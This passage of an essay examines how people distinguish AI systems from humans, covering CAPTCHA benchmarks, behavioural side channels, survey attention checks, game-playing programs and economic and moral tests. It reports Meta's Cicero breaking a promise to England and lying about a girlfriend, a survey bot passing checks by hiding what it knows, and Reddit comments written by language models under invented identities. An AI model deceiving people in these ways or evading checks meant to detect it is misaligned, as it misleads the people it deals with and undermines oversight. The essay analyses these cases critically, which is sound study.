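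These bots were specialised programs. Researchers have since tested general-purpose agents, AI models that look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that the leading agents did far worse than people on 20 types of puzzle. In *HLL* (2026), Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten types. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent of the ordinary set and 62 per cent of a harder one. The weakest solved 9 per cent of the ordinary set.

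The scores vary partly because the puzzles differ, but also because of the software that connects a model to the browser. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* ran its agents through a tool called Browser-Use. Zhang and colleagues point out that this tool can't perform some of the fine movements that puzzles require, and that in another benchmark every agent using it scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types. With better controls, the models might score higher than the 5.9 per cent in the table.

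Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tests. Before training, a small open model solved only 11.4 per cent of their puzzles, mainly because it seldom pressed the submit button. It solved 56.6 per cent of the four puzzle types that submit answers automatically. Training on examples raised its overall score to 70.5 per cent, and further training by trial and error raised it to 71.7 per cent, slightly above the three commercial models, which scored between 49.4 and 69.2 per cent.

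A site could still widen the remaining gap by setting each visitor more puzzles. With puzzles drawn at random from the 20 types, it would need to set 25 and require 22 correct answers to admit 94 per cent of people and only 5 per cent of these trained agents. At 15 seconds a puzzle, the test would take more than six minutes. Choosing the puzzles well would work better. The trained model trailed people by about 71 percentage points on four of the types and by only 12 on the other 16, so those four account for three-fifths of the gap. They separate people from machines well for now, even though the model had trained on all of them.

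Reports from September 2026 show how uneven the agents' abilities were. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) describes an Anthropic security report in which a CAPTCHA defeated an AI agent. According to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the agent had to pick the shape that didn't match the others and reconsidered its choice for so long that the puzzle expired. A Korean news report for Yonhap (Sim Jae-hoon, 2026) describes an AI that completed a 48-stage CAPTCHA-themed puzzle. Neither episode gives a success rate. Newer models have replaced most of those in the benchmarks, so current agents probably do better than the table suggests.

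### The way a visitor solves the puzzle

A site that can no longer rely on the answer can look at how the visitor produced it. Mouse paths, the order of clicks and the pauses between them are side channels. By the data processing inequality, a judge who has them as well as the answer can do at least as well as one who has only the answer.

*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 97 people and three commercial AI agents were given 30 short tasks, including two kinds of CAPTCHA. People and agents did equally well on the CAPTCHAs, but they clicked the squares in different orders and moved between rows and columns differently. Across the 13 tasks on which people and agents performed about equally, a classifier that saw only the results had an average AUROC of 0.55, close to guessing. A classifier that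 saw measures of how each participant worked reached 0.88, so the total variation distance between the distributions of those measures for people and for agents must have averaged at least 0.5.

Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a bot-detection company, so they have an interest in this result. The agents also hadn't tried to disguise how they worked. On three of the tasks, the team tested models trained to imitate people, including Centaur, which had learned from 10.7 million human decisions. A classifier judged 44 per cent of Centaur's runs to be human, compared with at most 20 per cent for the commercial agents. Training a model directly on the measures that distinguished agents from people made its behaviour even more human, but most of that advantage disappeared on tasks it hadn't trained for. A test of this kind may therefore work for longer if its designers keep changing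 the task.

Song and colleagues reached a similar result by changing the rule for passing. In one version of their benchmark, an agent had to give the right answer and leave a plausible record of clicks and drags. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88 to 24 per cent on the eight puzzle types with this rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45 per cent. The agents had often found the right answer in a way the rules didn't accept. Some people would fail for the same reason, since a rule that expects a continuous drag could reject someone who moves a slider with the keyboard.

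### Gates without a puzzle

Many visitors never see a puzzle. In Searles and colleagues' study, 85 per cent of the participants who met the easier setting of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 only had to tick a box. Its successor, reCAPTCHA v3, shows nothing and gives each visit a score from 0 to 1. By default, a site treats anything above 0.5 as human. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four major bot-detection services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites. They found at least one on 35,786 sites, and 67 per cent of these used v3.

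reCAPTCHA v3's score depends heavily on who the visitor appears to be. Plesner and colleagues had already found evidence that v2 relied on cookies and browsing history. Ousat and colleagues kept the agent and its task the same and changed only the browser and account it used. With some combinations, reCAPTCHA v3 rejected the agent in all 20 trials, and with another it admitted the agent almost every time. In these trials, reCAPTCHA v3 was therefore measuring the reputation of an account.

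The second half of von Ahn and colleagues' bet was that anyone who broke a CAPTCHA would have solved a hard AI problem. That does not hold for a gate that checks reputation, because no such problem protects it. Whoever gets past has only acquired something the gate accepts, like the attacker who obtained the secret book.

Gates also impose a cost, which some defenders now treat as their main purpose. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) calls the original premise economic, because the task was meant to be cheap for a person and expensive for software. hCaptcha (2026), which sells such puzzles, argues that they remain useful because they slow attacks and make them more expensive. But the seven commercial solving services that Ousat and colleagues tested charge only $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 puzzles. They passed every trial against reCAPTCHA v2, but an average of only 23 per cent against v3. At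 these prices, the 21,156 votes for MIT would have cost between $2 and $106. A puzzle therefore deters only abuse that earns less than half a cent per attempt, and often much less.

CAPTCHAs also burden the people who take them. Of 574 people who began a paid study by Searles and colleagues, 174 gave up before finishing. Solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more per puzzle than a 20-year-old. Von Ahn and colleagues warned in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail tests that depend on colour. Audio puzzles help people who can't see the images, but programs can solve those too. Plesner and colleagues note that reCAPTCHA also limits how many audio puzzles a user may solve.

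Reputation scores exclude a different group. Plesner and colleagues warn that people without a convincing browsing history may lose access to important services, which is one reason sites keep image puzzles as a fallback. Someone who deletes cookies or uses a new computer may look as suspicious as a bot. The scores compare visitors with people who have ordinary habits and software, so anyone else risks being classified as a machine.

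The chance that a rejected visitor is a bot also depends on the share of all visitors that are bots, which nobody knows exactly. Fortune (2026) reported that detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern. They therefore miss agents that browse like people.

### Attention checks in surveys

Online surveys use similar tests. Many pay for each completed questionnaire, which tempts some people to answer without reading and others to have a program answer for them. Researchers therefore add attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer or a question about something the respondent has just read.

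These checks were an imperfect measure of attention even among people. Lundmark, Krosnick and Wichgers (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, examined how experimental results changed when researchers dropped everyone who failed. The measured effects became slightly stronger, but the conclusions stayed the same and the researchers lost 40 per cent of their data. Screening people with subtle trap questions made no difference to the effects. The people who failed had clearly been paying some attention.

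*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that answers surveys on its own and passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of such checks. The checks included instructions to follow, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", which are questions that a language model can answer but most people can't. A correct answer to one of these gives the program away, so it has to hide what it knows, like the witness in Turing's paper who gets a sum wrong. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that "a coherent response is a human response".

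The study shows that the checks can't keep such a program out, but it doesn't measure how many survey answers already come from one. It also suggests that removing everyone who fails could make a sample worse. Suppose 5 per cent of respondents are programs that pass 99.8 per cent of the time, and people pass 60 per cent of the time, roughly in line with the data that Lundmark and colleagues lost. Removing everyone who fails would then raise the programs' share of the sample from 5 to 8 per cent. The two studies used different checks, so these numbers are only illustrative, but the share will rise whenever programs pass more often than people.

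Survey researchers are turning to the same alternatives as websites. *CogArena* (2026) tests whether agents in online psychology experiments reproduce the patterns that people reliably show, which extends the check from single answers to behaviour across a whole task. Pew Research Center (2026) used a survey of 11,114 American adults to compare trap questions with a commercial screening system and with matching respondents to a national voter file. A match is evidence that the named person exists, but that person could still have let a program answer. Some real people won't match, so requiring a match also excludes respondents for a reason unrelated to how they answer.

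### Gates that admit only machines

Some sites now want to admit AI agents and keep people out. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test for these sites that reverses the original CAPTCHA design by setting a language task with a time limit that a capable AI agent can meet and a person can't. Its preliminary evaluation supports the claim that the test separates the two. Speed was also a clue in the chess experiments, where an experimenter delayed the engines' replies to hide it.

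A person can get past the gate by having an AI model solve the puzzle, just as an attacker can get past an ordinary CAPTCHA by paying a person to solve it. Passing shows that a capable program produced the answer, but a person may still be telling it what to do. *aCAPTCHA* also cites Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard under which agents identify themselves to websites with a cryptographic signature. The signature checks identity rather than ability, and can show a site which organisation an agent belongs to.

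Without such proof, a claim to be an agent is easy to fake. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* that attackers at one online marketplace had disguised 414,210 visits as traffic from an AI agent while testing stolen login details. Elsewhere, a real AI agent had passed as a person using an ordinary desktop browser. A signature would make it harder to pose as an agent, but it wouldn't stop a correctly identified agent from testing stolen login details on its owner's instructions.

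Passing any of these checks justifies letting the visitor in, but it is no reason to trust what the visitor does afterwards. Someone who reads a distorted word correctly may open an account in order to send spam. A failure is just as hard to interpret. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, two AI products, Manus and Comet, passed none of the checks. Manus tried but couldn't complete them, while Comet refused to fill in the login forms because doing so might help someone bypass a security measure. A site that recorded only passes and failures would have treated the two alike.

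## Machines that played or posted without saying so

Unlike judges in an experiment, people who meet a program in an online game or discussion usually don't know that it may be a machine, so their failure to notice it is weaker evidence that it behaves like a person. An undisclosed machine is exposed only if somebody wonders about it, reaches the right conclusion and says so. Suppose 5 per cent of players wonder, 60 per cent of those recognise the machine and half of those mention it. Only 1.5 per cent of players would then report it, even if judges asked to look for it would catch it 60 per cent of the time.

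Silence isn't enough to calculate a detectability score either, because nobody records how often players privately suspect human opponents of being machines. The developers who accepted Repairnator's patches also voiced no suspicion. An unprompted suspicion is more informative, because something must have seemed odd enough to prompt it, but it can still be wrong. In the two earliest cases below, people suspected that a human was behind a machine.

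### The man inside the Turk

The Turk, a figure in Turkish dress seated behind a chest with a chessboard on top, seemed to play chess by clockwork. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, built it in 1769, and a chess player hidden in the chest chose its moves. Its later owner, Johann Maelzel, took it to America, where the writer Edgar Allan Poe saw it in Richmond, Virginia. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, most people already suspected a human operator and wondered how he did it. In an 1836 article in the Southern Literary Messenger, Poe tried to prove that someone was inside.

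He was right, but his arguments from chess were bad. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. Each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, he reasoned, but no chess move does, so only a mind could choose one. But the next position doesn't have to be predictable if the machine has a rule for choosing a move in any position, as Turing's paper machine did.

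Poe also argued that a real machine would never lose, because whoever discovered how to make a machine play chess could extend the same principle until it won every game. Library of America (2018) describes this as overconfidence in the invincibility of technology based on logic. But a machine can follow a poor rule for choosing moves and lose. And if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no machine could force a win every time.

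Poe's better evidence came from watching the exhibition rather than the chess. His essay, which Project Gutenberg reprints, lists 17 observations. When Maelzel wound the machine up, the sound suggested that the key turned an axis with no spring or weight attached, so the clockwork probably drove nothing. Maelzel varied the order in which he opened the doors to show the interior, but never in a way that would have exposed a man moving between compartments. This is good evidence because Poe's theory implied which orders Maelzel had to avoid. The strongest evidence was that an assistant named Schlumberger was never visible during a game, and that the chess exhibitions stopped when he fell ill in Richmond.

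In *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player*, the chess blogger batgirl reprints an 1857 account by Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father was among the Turk's last owners. Mitchell names Schlumberger as Maelzel's best operator. Poe wrote that Schlumberger sat up inside the figure and watched the board through gauze, but Mitchell says he stayed in the chest and watched small iron discs hanging under the board, which moved when the opponent's magnetised pieces did.

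If Mitchell is right, an experiment that Poe considered conclusive is hard to explain. The opponent sat at a separate table, and Maelzel copied the moves from one board to the other. Poe wrote that if the opponent took back a move just as the Turk's shoulder began to stir, the arm stayed still, although Maelzel had his back turned and hadn't yet changed the Turk's board. An operator who could see only the discs would not have known that the move had been taken back. Either Poe misjudged what he saw or someone signalled to the operator. Even if Poe saw correctly, the result would show only that something, not necessarily a mind, was sensing the opponent's board.

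The Turk's winning record was poor evidence too. Mitchell says it usually played endings from a booklet of 17 positions, in which whoever moved first could win, and that it always moved first. Eyewitness testimony had little effect on its reputation either. In 1827 two boys on a roof in Baltimore saw Schlumberger climb out of the machine after a performance in the heat. A local newspaper printed the story, but a better-known paper dismissed it as Maelzel's publicity.

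### Kasparov's suspicion

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. After losing the second game, he suspected that a strong human player had helped the computer.

Kasparov's suspicion centred on moves 36 and 37. Silver (2015) explains in *Deep Blue's cheating move* that chess programs of the time were notorious for grabbing material, and Kasparov had left pawns for Deep Blue's queen to take. If it had taken them, he could have pushed a pawn and freed his pieces. Instead, Deep Blue exchanged one pair of pawns and then put its bishop in front of the pawn Kasparov wanted to push. Passing up material to deny an opponent any activity was what people expected of a grandmaster.

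At the end of the game, by contrast, Deep Blue made a mistake that seemed too simple for a machine. Kasparov resigned after move 45, and the next day his team told him that he could have drawn by checking Deep Blue's king repeatedly. In *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, the forum user Leto quotes Kasparov's 2017 book, *Deep Thinking*, in which he recalls asking how a computer that had played so well could miss something so simple. He had not looked hard for the draw because he was sure that a machine would have seen a long series of checks coming. His theory of how machines play led him to give up half a point, as well as to suspect a human.

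Deep Blue's moves became much less mysterious once later programs chose them too. Silver found that three leading engines of 2015 all chose its pawn exchange. Kasparov writes that the engine on his laptop slightly preferred the bishop move in under ten seconds. The moves had seemed human because no program he knew played that way, and IBM had not let him see any of Deep Blue's games before the match.

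This shows that a machine could find the moves, but not that Deep Blue found them unaided. Its logs are more direct evidence. In the comments under Silver's article, a reader quotes Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had trained Deep Blue, as saying that the logs show it ranked each move first just before playing it. The reader objects that IBM could have altered them, and IBM dismantled the computer without a rematch, so nobody could repeat the test. But alteration is only a possibility, and Kasparov now answers "no" when asked whether Deep Blue cheated (Schaeffer, 2017, *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine*).

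Deep Blue did have legitimate human help. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that the programmers learned from sessions with Benjamin to line up rooks behind a pawn first and choose later when to exchange it and open the line, and that they wrote this strategy into the program. The moves listed in Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* fit this description, since Deep Blue had both rooks behind its pawn by move 25 and waited until move 36 to exchange it. Kasparov may have been right that the moves reflected a grandmaster's ideas but wrong about when a person had supplied them.

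### Anonymous accounts in Go and *StarCraft*

In the last days of 2016, an unknown player called Master began beating the world's best Go players in fast online games. The European Go Federation's *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* reports that Master won 60 games in a row and that suspicion grew with the number of wins. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players* reports that the professional Gu Li offered 100,000 yuan to any human who could beat Master. On 4 January 2017, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, confirmed that Master was a new version of AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes him explaining that the team played the games to check that the new version was working as well as they hoped.

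Master's strength revealed that it was a machine, but only over many games. A human champion who won 90 per cent of games against the same opponents would win 60 in a row about once in 560 attempts, and one who won 80 per cent would do so about once in 650,000. The streak showed that Master was stronger than any known person, but not that its moves were unlike a person's. A weaker version with the same style might have attracted no attention.

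AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, played anonymously on the game's European servers in 2019. The publisher, Blizzard, announced the trial and let players choose whether to take part, but didn't tell them which games would be against AlphaStar. AlphaStar ended up ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, according to DeepMind (2019).

Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* describes how some players detected AlphaStar. After about 50 games, they first noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. They then watched replays from those accounts and saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person, even though DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's reflexes to those of experienced players. DeepMind responded by switching accounts regularly.

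The replays had contained the evidence from the start, but with about 90,000 players in the region, nobody could have examined every account closely. The matching game counts, a side channel, narrowed the search to three accounts. The replays then provided much stronger evidence than any opponent had been able to gather during a battle.

### Cicero's promises

In the board game *Diplomacy*, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves all at once, and no rule makes them keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero, a program from Meta, played 40 games in an online league whose other players weren't told it was a program. Cicero played with 82 people, sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top 10 per cent of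 those who had played more than one game.

No message during the games showed that a player thought Cicero was a program, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. At the invented rates from the start of this section, 82 players would produce about one report even if judges could recognise Cicero 60 per cent of the time when asked. The setting also helped Cicero go unnoticed. Players had five minutes per round to negotiate with up to six others, and most messages concerned the next move, whereas interrogators in the chat experiments could spend all their time testing the witness.

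Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke with. This claim rests on Cicero's design, in which one part of the program predicted what everyone would do and chose a plan. A language model then wrote messages based on that plan, and filters removed many that made no sense or conflicted with it. Cicero was therefore meant to propose only what it intended at that moment, but it could later change its plan and break a promise that had been sincere.

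In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) used messages from the games to dispute the description. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea, and once England trusted it, told Germany that the attack could go ahead. In another game, Cicero attacked Russia despite an agreement not to, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first. Cicero also once went offline for ten minutes, and told a player who asked where it had been that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

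These examples are different kinds of failure. The attack on Russia could be a change of plan, which Meta's standard allows. The promise to England is harder to excuse, because Cicero had already arranged the attack with Germany. The claim about a girlfriend was false, but comparing messages with planned moves can't catch it because it wasn't about a move. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of a goal other than the truth, so they don't need to show that Cicero intended to lie when it wrote a message. Much of the disagreement comes from this difference in definitions.

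Their examples show that Cicero was sometimes dishonest, but a few chosen cases can't establish how often it deceived people. Measuring that requires comparing many messages with the moves that followed. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) did this for two dozen new games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and had limited ability to deceive or persuade.

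Neither side cited the players' belief that Cicero was a person, because it had no bearing on whether Cicero was honest. People often lie to each other in *Diplomacy*, so either an honest or a treacherous program could pass as human. The players who received Cicero's promises also couldn't tell on their own whether they were honest. England saw only its own conversation with France, and needed the messages to Germany to learn that the promise was false when Cicero made it.

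### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts that posed as ordinary members to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models, to find out how persuasive the comments were.

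The experiment compared three kinds of comment. The first responded only to the post. The second came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For the third, another model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier Reddit activity, so that the comment could appeal to them personally. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments, and that members had never raised concerns that AI might have written them.

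Members' silence is weak evidence that the comments were indistinguishable from human ones. Nobody had asked them to judge, and the forum's rules barred them from accusing each other of bad faith in the comments, so anyone with doubts had a reason to keep quiet. The researchers also read the comments before posting them and could drop any that looked wrong. The deltas measure persuasion, and a reader could find an argument convincing but still suspect that a machine wrote it. Even the comparison with human comments is loose, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters.

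The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that members had not consented to take part in research, that the researchers had profiled them, and that the forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. One account had posed as a survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

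The researchers replied that the study had to be secret to be realistic and that the public should know how persuasive AI can be. The first reason explains why they didn't warn people beforehand, but not why the posts needed to include an invented history of abuse. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

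The false identities raise the same difficulty as Cicero's promise to England. A reader can check the reasoning in a comment by a supposed trauma counsellor, but can't tell from the text whether the counsellor exists. The moderators found out because the researchers told them after the last comment was posted.

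## Tests that compare human and machine choices and moral judgements

Economists have designed games in which players decide how much money to keep and how much to share. Almost every move in these games reveals something about how a player treats other people, while a chess move reveals little. Because a single number can be evidence of generosity or trust, these games offer the best chance of detecting an alignment-relevant trait when the judge sees very little.

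### Six games and a scoring rule

*A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared how two versions of ChatGPT and 88,595 people played the same games. The people, mostly college and high school students, had played on a teaching platform. The paper's "ChatGPT-3" ran on GPT-3.5, and its "ChatGPT-4" ran on GPT-4. Each version played every role 30 times. The researchers couldn't pay a chatbot, so they asked it what it would do.

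| Game | The choice | What ChatGPT-4 did |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Divide a sum with a partner who has no say | Gave exactly half |
| Ultimatum | Offer a split; if the partner rejects it, both get nothing | Offered exactly half; as the partner, most often accepted as little as $1 |
| Trust | Send money, which triples on the way; the receiver decides how much to return | Sent about half; returned more than people did on average |
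| Public goods | Pay into a pool that gives each of four players half its total | Paid in more than people did on average |
| Bomb risk | Open some of 100 boxes for a reward each, but lose everything if one holds the bomb | Mostly opened 50, which maximises expected winnings |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate or defect, five times | Cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, against 45.1% for people |

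If the first player in the trust game sends $50, the second receives $150. Many people kept it all, as a selfish player would, but neither chatbot ever did. ChatGPT-4 usually returned $100, which is the original $50 plus half of the $100 profit. When more money was at stake, it returned only half of what it had received. Human players in a large set of earlier experiments returned 37 per cent on average, or about $56 of the $150.

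Mei and colleagues used a counting rule instead of human judges. They repeatedly drew one choice by the chatbot and one by a random person, and counted whichever was more common among people as the more human. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn the most together if both cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting while the other cooperates. People defected in 54.9 per cent of first rounds, so the rule treats defection as the more human choice. ChatGPT-4 defected 8.3 per cent of the time. It counted as more human than the person only when it defected and the person cooperated, which happens in 3.8 per cent of pairs (0.083 × 0.451). It counted as less human in 50.3 per cent of pairs and tied in the rest.

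A program that always defected would win 45.1 per cent of pairs and never lose. Yet a judge who knew the habits of this program and ChatGPT-4 could tell either one from people about equally well. The total variation distance from people is 0.45 for the program and 0.47 for ChatGPT-4, so the best judge would be right about 73 per cent of the time with each. The distance measures how unusual a machine's choices are, but not whether they are unusually kind or selfish.

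Averaged over all the games, ChatGPT-4 won 45.2 per cent of pairs and lost 31.3 per cent, so it passed by this rule. ChatGPT-3 failed, winning 30 per cent and losing 45.3 per cent. The rule favours popular choices, as French's test of invented names did. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that a program that always made the most popular choice could never lose, although a judge who knew its habits would identify it whenever the human chose differently. They preferred the simpler rule because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge. The choice of rule may matter more with newer models, since studies reviewed in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that more capable models vary their choices less.

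Mei and colleagues also estimated how much each player cared about the partner's earnings. They assumed that players try to maximise

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff,

where a *b* of 1 is complete selfishness. The best fit across all the games was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people. In the ultimatum game alone, however, the best fit was 1. A fixed level of generosity therefore doesn't explain everything ChatGPT did. Even an equal split has more than one explanation, because in the ultimatum game it is both a fair offer and a safe way to avoid rejection.

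### Different games and different wording

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games against other models and some simple programs. One program defected in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in all the others, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Mei and colleagues, by contrast, had found that ChatGPT-4 retaliated after a defection but often went back to cooperating, even if the other player didn't.

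Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Akata and colleagues labelled the choices "F" and "J", allowed only a one-token answer and always took the model's most likely one. Mei and colleagues used the instructions written for students. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when Akata and colleagues reordered or relabelled the options or replaced points with dollars. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round three. This is a sensible reason to forgive, so the change doesn't mean that GPT-4's choices were arbitrary, but it does mean that whether GPT-4 is "generous" or "unforgiving" depends on the situation.

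Their second game rewards two players for choosing the same option, although each prefers a different one. People often settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a program that alternated, and both players lost points. It could detect the pattern, because when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was right from the fifth round onwards. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it started to take turns in round six. A judge who saw only the original moves might have called GPT-4 selfish or slow to learn, but neither description would have been a good guide to how it played when it had to predict first.

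Newer tests confirm that models can resemble people only superficially. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve openly available models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, on five kinds of game. In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models compared made first-round contributions close to the human average. No model matched people in the last rounds, when people usually contribute much less, so a judge who saw only the first move would have missed the difference.

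Bin Tareaf also changed the presentation of each game while keeping the information the same. Swapping the order of two listed actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, but this was an extreme case. Such changes had a detectable effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes in what the models were told or how they ran, such as moral labels for the actions or a shorter memory, had an effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

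Another of his tests examined whether models respond to the payoffs or repeat results that may have been in their training data. Rejecting an offer earns nothing in the usual ultimatum game, but in his variant it earned 40 points, so a player who wanted points would reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the only one with special training in reasoning, set its threshold at 40. Two moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, two moved them in the wrong direction and three showed no clear threshold. A model that rejects low offers in the usual game may therefore seem to care about fairness when it is repeating a familiar pattern.

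Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested whether a description of a language model's choices still holds when the wording of a task changes. They wrote many versions of each of seven economic tasks, keeping the payoffs the same but changing details such as whether the other player was "Participant 365" or "Employee 47". They fitted a simple statistical model to a language model's choices in some versions and used it to predict choices in another. These predictions were often worse than those of a statistical model fitted to the new version itself. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other language models.

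Dong and colleagues connect this to alignment. They argue that if only the payoffs matter to the person relying on a system, and each set of payoffs has one best way to act, then an aligned system must act the same way whatever the wording of the problem. A system whose choices change with irrelevant wording therefore can't be aligned in every version. The argument assumes that the wording is irrelevant, but a label such as "employee" might reasonably suggest different obligations. Consistency also doesn't show that a system is aligned, because a system could cheat its partner under every wording.

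People's choices in these games also change easily. They give less in the dictator game if the rules also allow them to take money from their partner, according to research cited in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026). Evidence on whether these choices predict conduct outside the laboratory is mixed. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2005 study by Karlan in which trustworthiness in a trust game predicted whether people repaid loans, and a 2019 study by Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez in which such games didn't predict small good deeds.

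For language models, some results do carry over from one setting to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's choices in one game could be as informative about its preferences in another as the instructions that had assigned those preferences. This is good evidence that choices alone can reveal a disposition that persists across games. But both settings were games, and the instructions gave each model a character to play, which may have made it more consistent than it would otherwise be. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* also cites a 2026 study in which models' choices between efficiency and equality predicted their political slant. That result extends beyond games, though political slant is still a matter of what a model says. To learn whether a model that shares money in a dictator game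 also reports its own mistakes at work, an employer would need measurements of both behaviours.

### Moral judgements without a name attached

A test of moral judgement can give the judge more information than a test of choices alone, since the witness can give reasons. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral Turing test, in which the interrogator may ask only about morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if the interrogator can't identify it more often than chance. They also described a version in which the interrogator reads about things the person and the machine have done, with every clue to their identity removed.

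They saw that a machine could fail either version by being consistently better than people, so they suggested a comparative test. The judge compares a machine with a person and says which is less moral. The machine passes if it isn't picked more often than the person is.

Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals, even if the judge sees actions as well as words. A machine might pass by deceiving the judge, or with bad reasoning that happened to resemble a person's. It might also behave worse than it could because it was imitating people's faults. They wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and use to predict what they will do. Such reasoning would be better evidence than any imitation, but it is hard to get from a language model, because developers train the model on examples and don't write its reasoning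 step by step.

The moral Turing test still has defenders, such as Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*. One point in its favour is that people also have to judge each other's morals from words and actions. But they seldom do so from a few paragraphs by a stranger, and they give more weight to what someone does when honesty would put them at a disadvantage.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on written judgements. They asked 68 philosophy students to explain why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They selected the best student answer for each act and paired it with GPT-4's first answer. They then asked 286 American adults which answer in each pair was better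 in various ways, without mentioning that a machine had written any of them.

The participants preferred GPT-4's answers overall. They rated the source of those answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and as a better person. Ratings of compassion did not differ significantly. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, even though the researchers had picked the human answers for their quality.

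Next, the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked the participants to identify it. They were right 71 per cent of the time on average, and four in five were right on more than half of the pairs. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary test. Like people who played against programs without being told, most participants had not looked for a machine until they had a reason to. Before the researchers mentioned the computer, only seven had guessed that something other than a person might have written the answers.

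Aharoni and colleagues' results offer little support for their suggestion that the quality of GPT-4's answers may have given it away. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for moral offences than for breaches of convention, so if quality had been the main clue, they should have identified it more easily on the moral offences. They did slightly worse on those, at 70 per cent against 73 for breaches of convention. Style is a likelier explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Seventy per cent of participants said that the answers differed in length, and the same share mentioned word choice. GPT-4 was also not told to sound like a student, and such an instruction might have made it harder to identify.

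The ratings for virtue and trustworthiness are also weak evidence of GPT-4's character. A paragraph condemning armed robbery shows that its author can explain why robbery is wrong, but a con artist could write the same paragraph. The participants inferred a disposition from this skill without seeing GPT-4 do anything. The version of the test that describes actions would provide some of the missing evidence if it included situations in which the agent could have gained by acting badly.

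### Why likeness to people is the wrong standard

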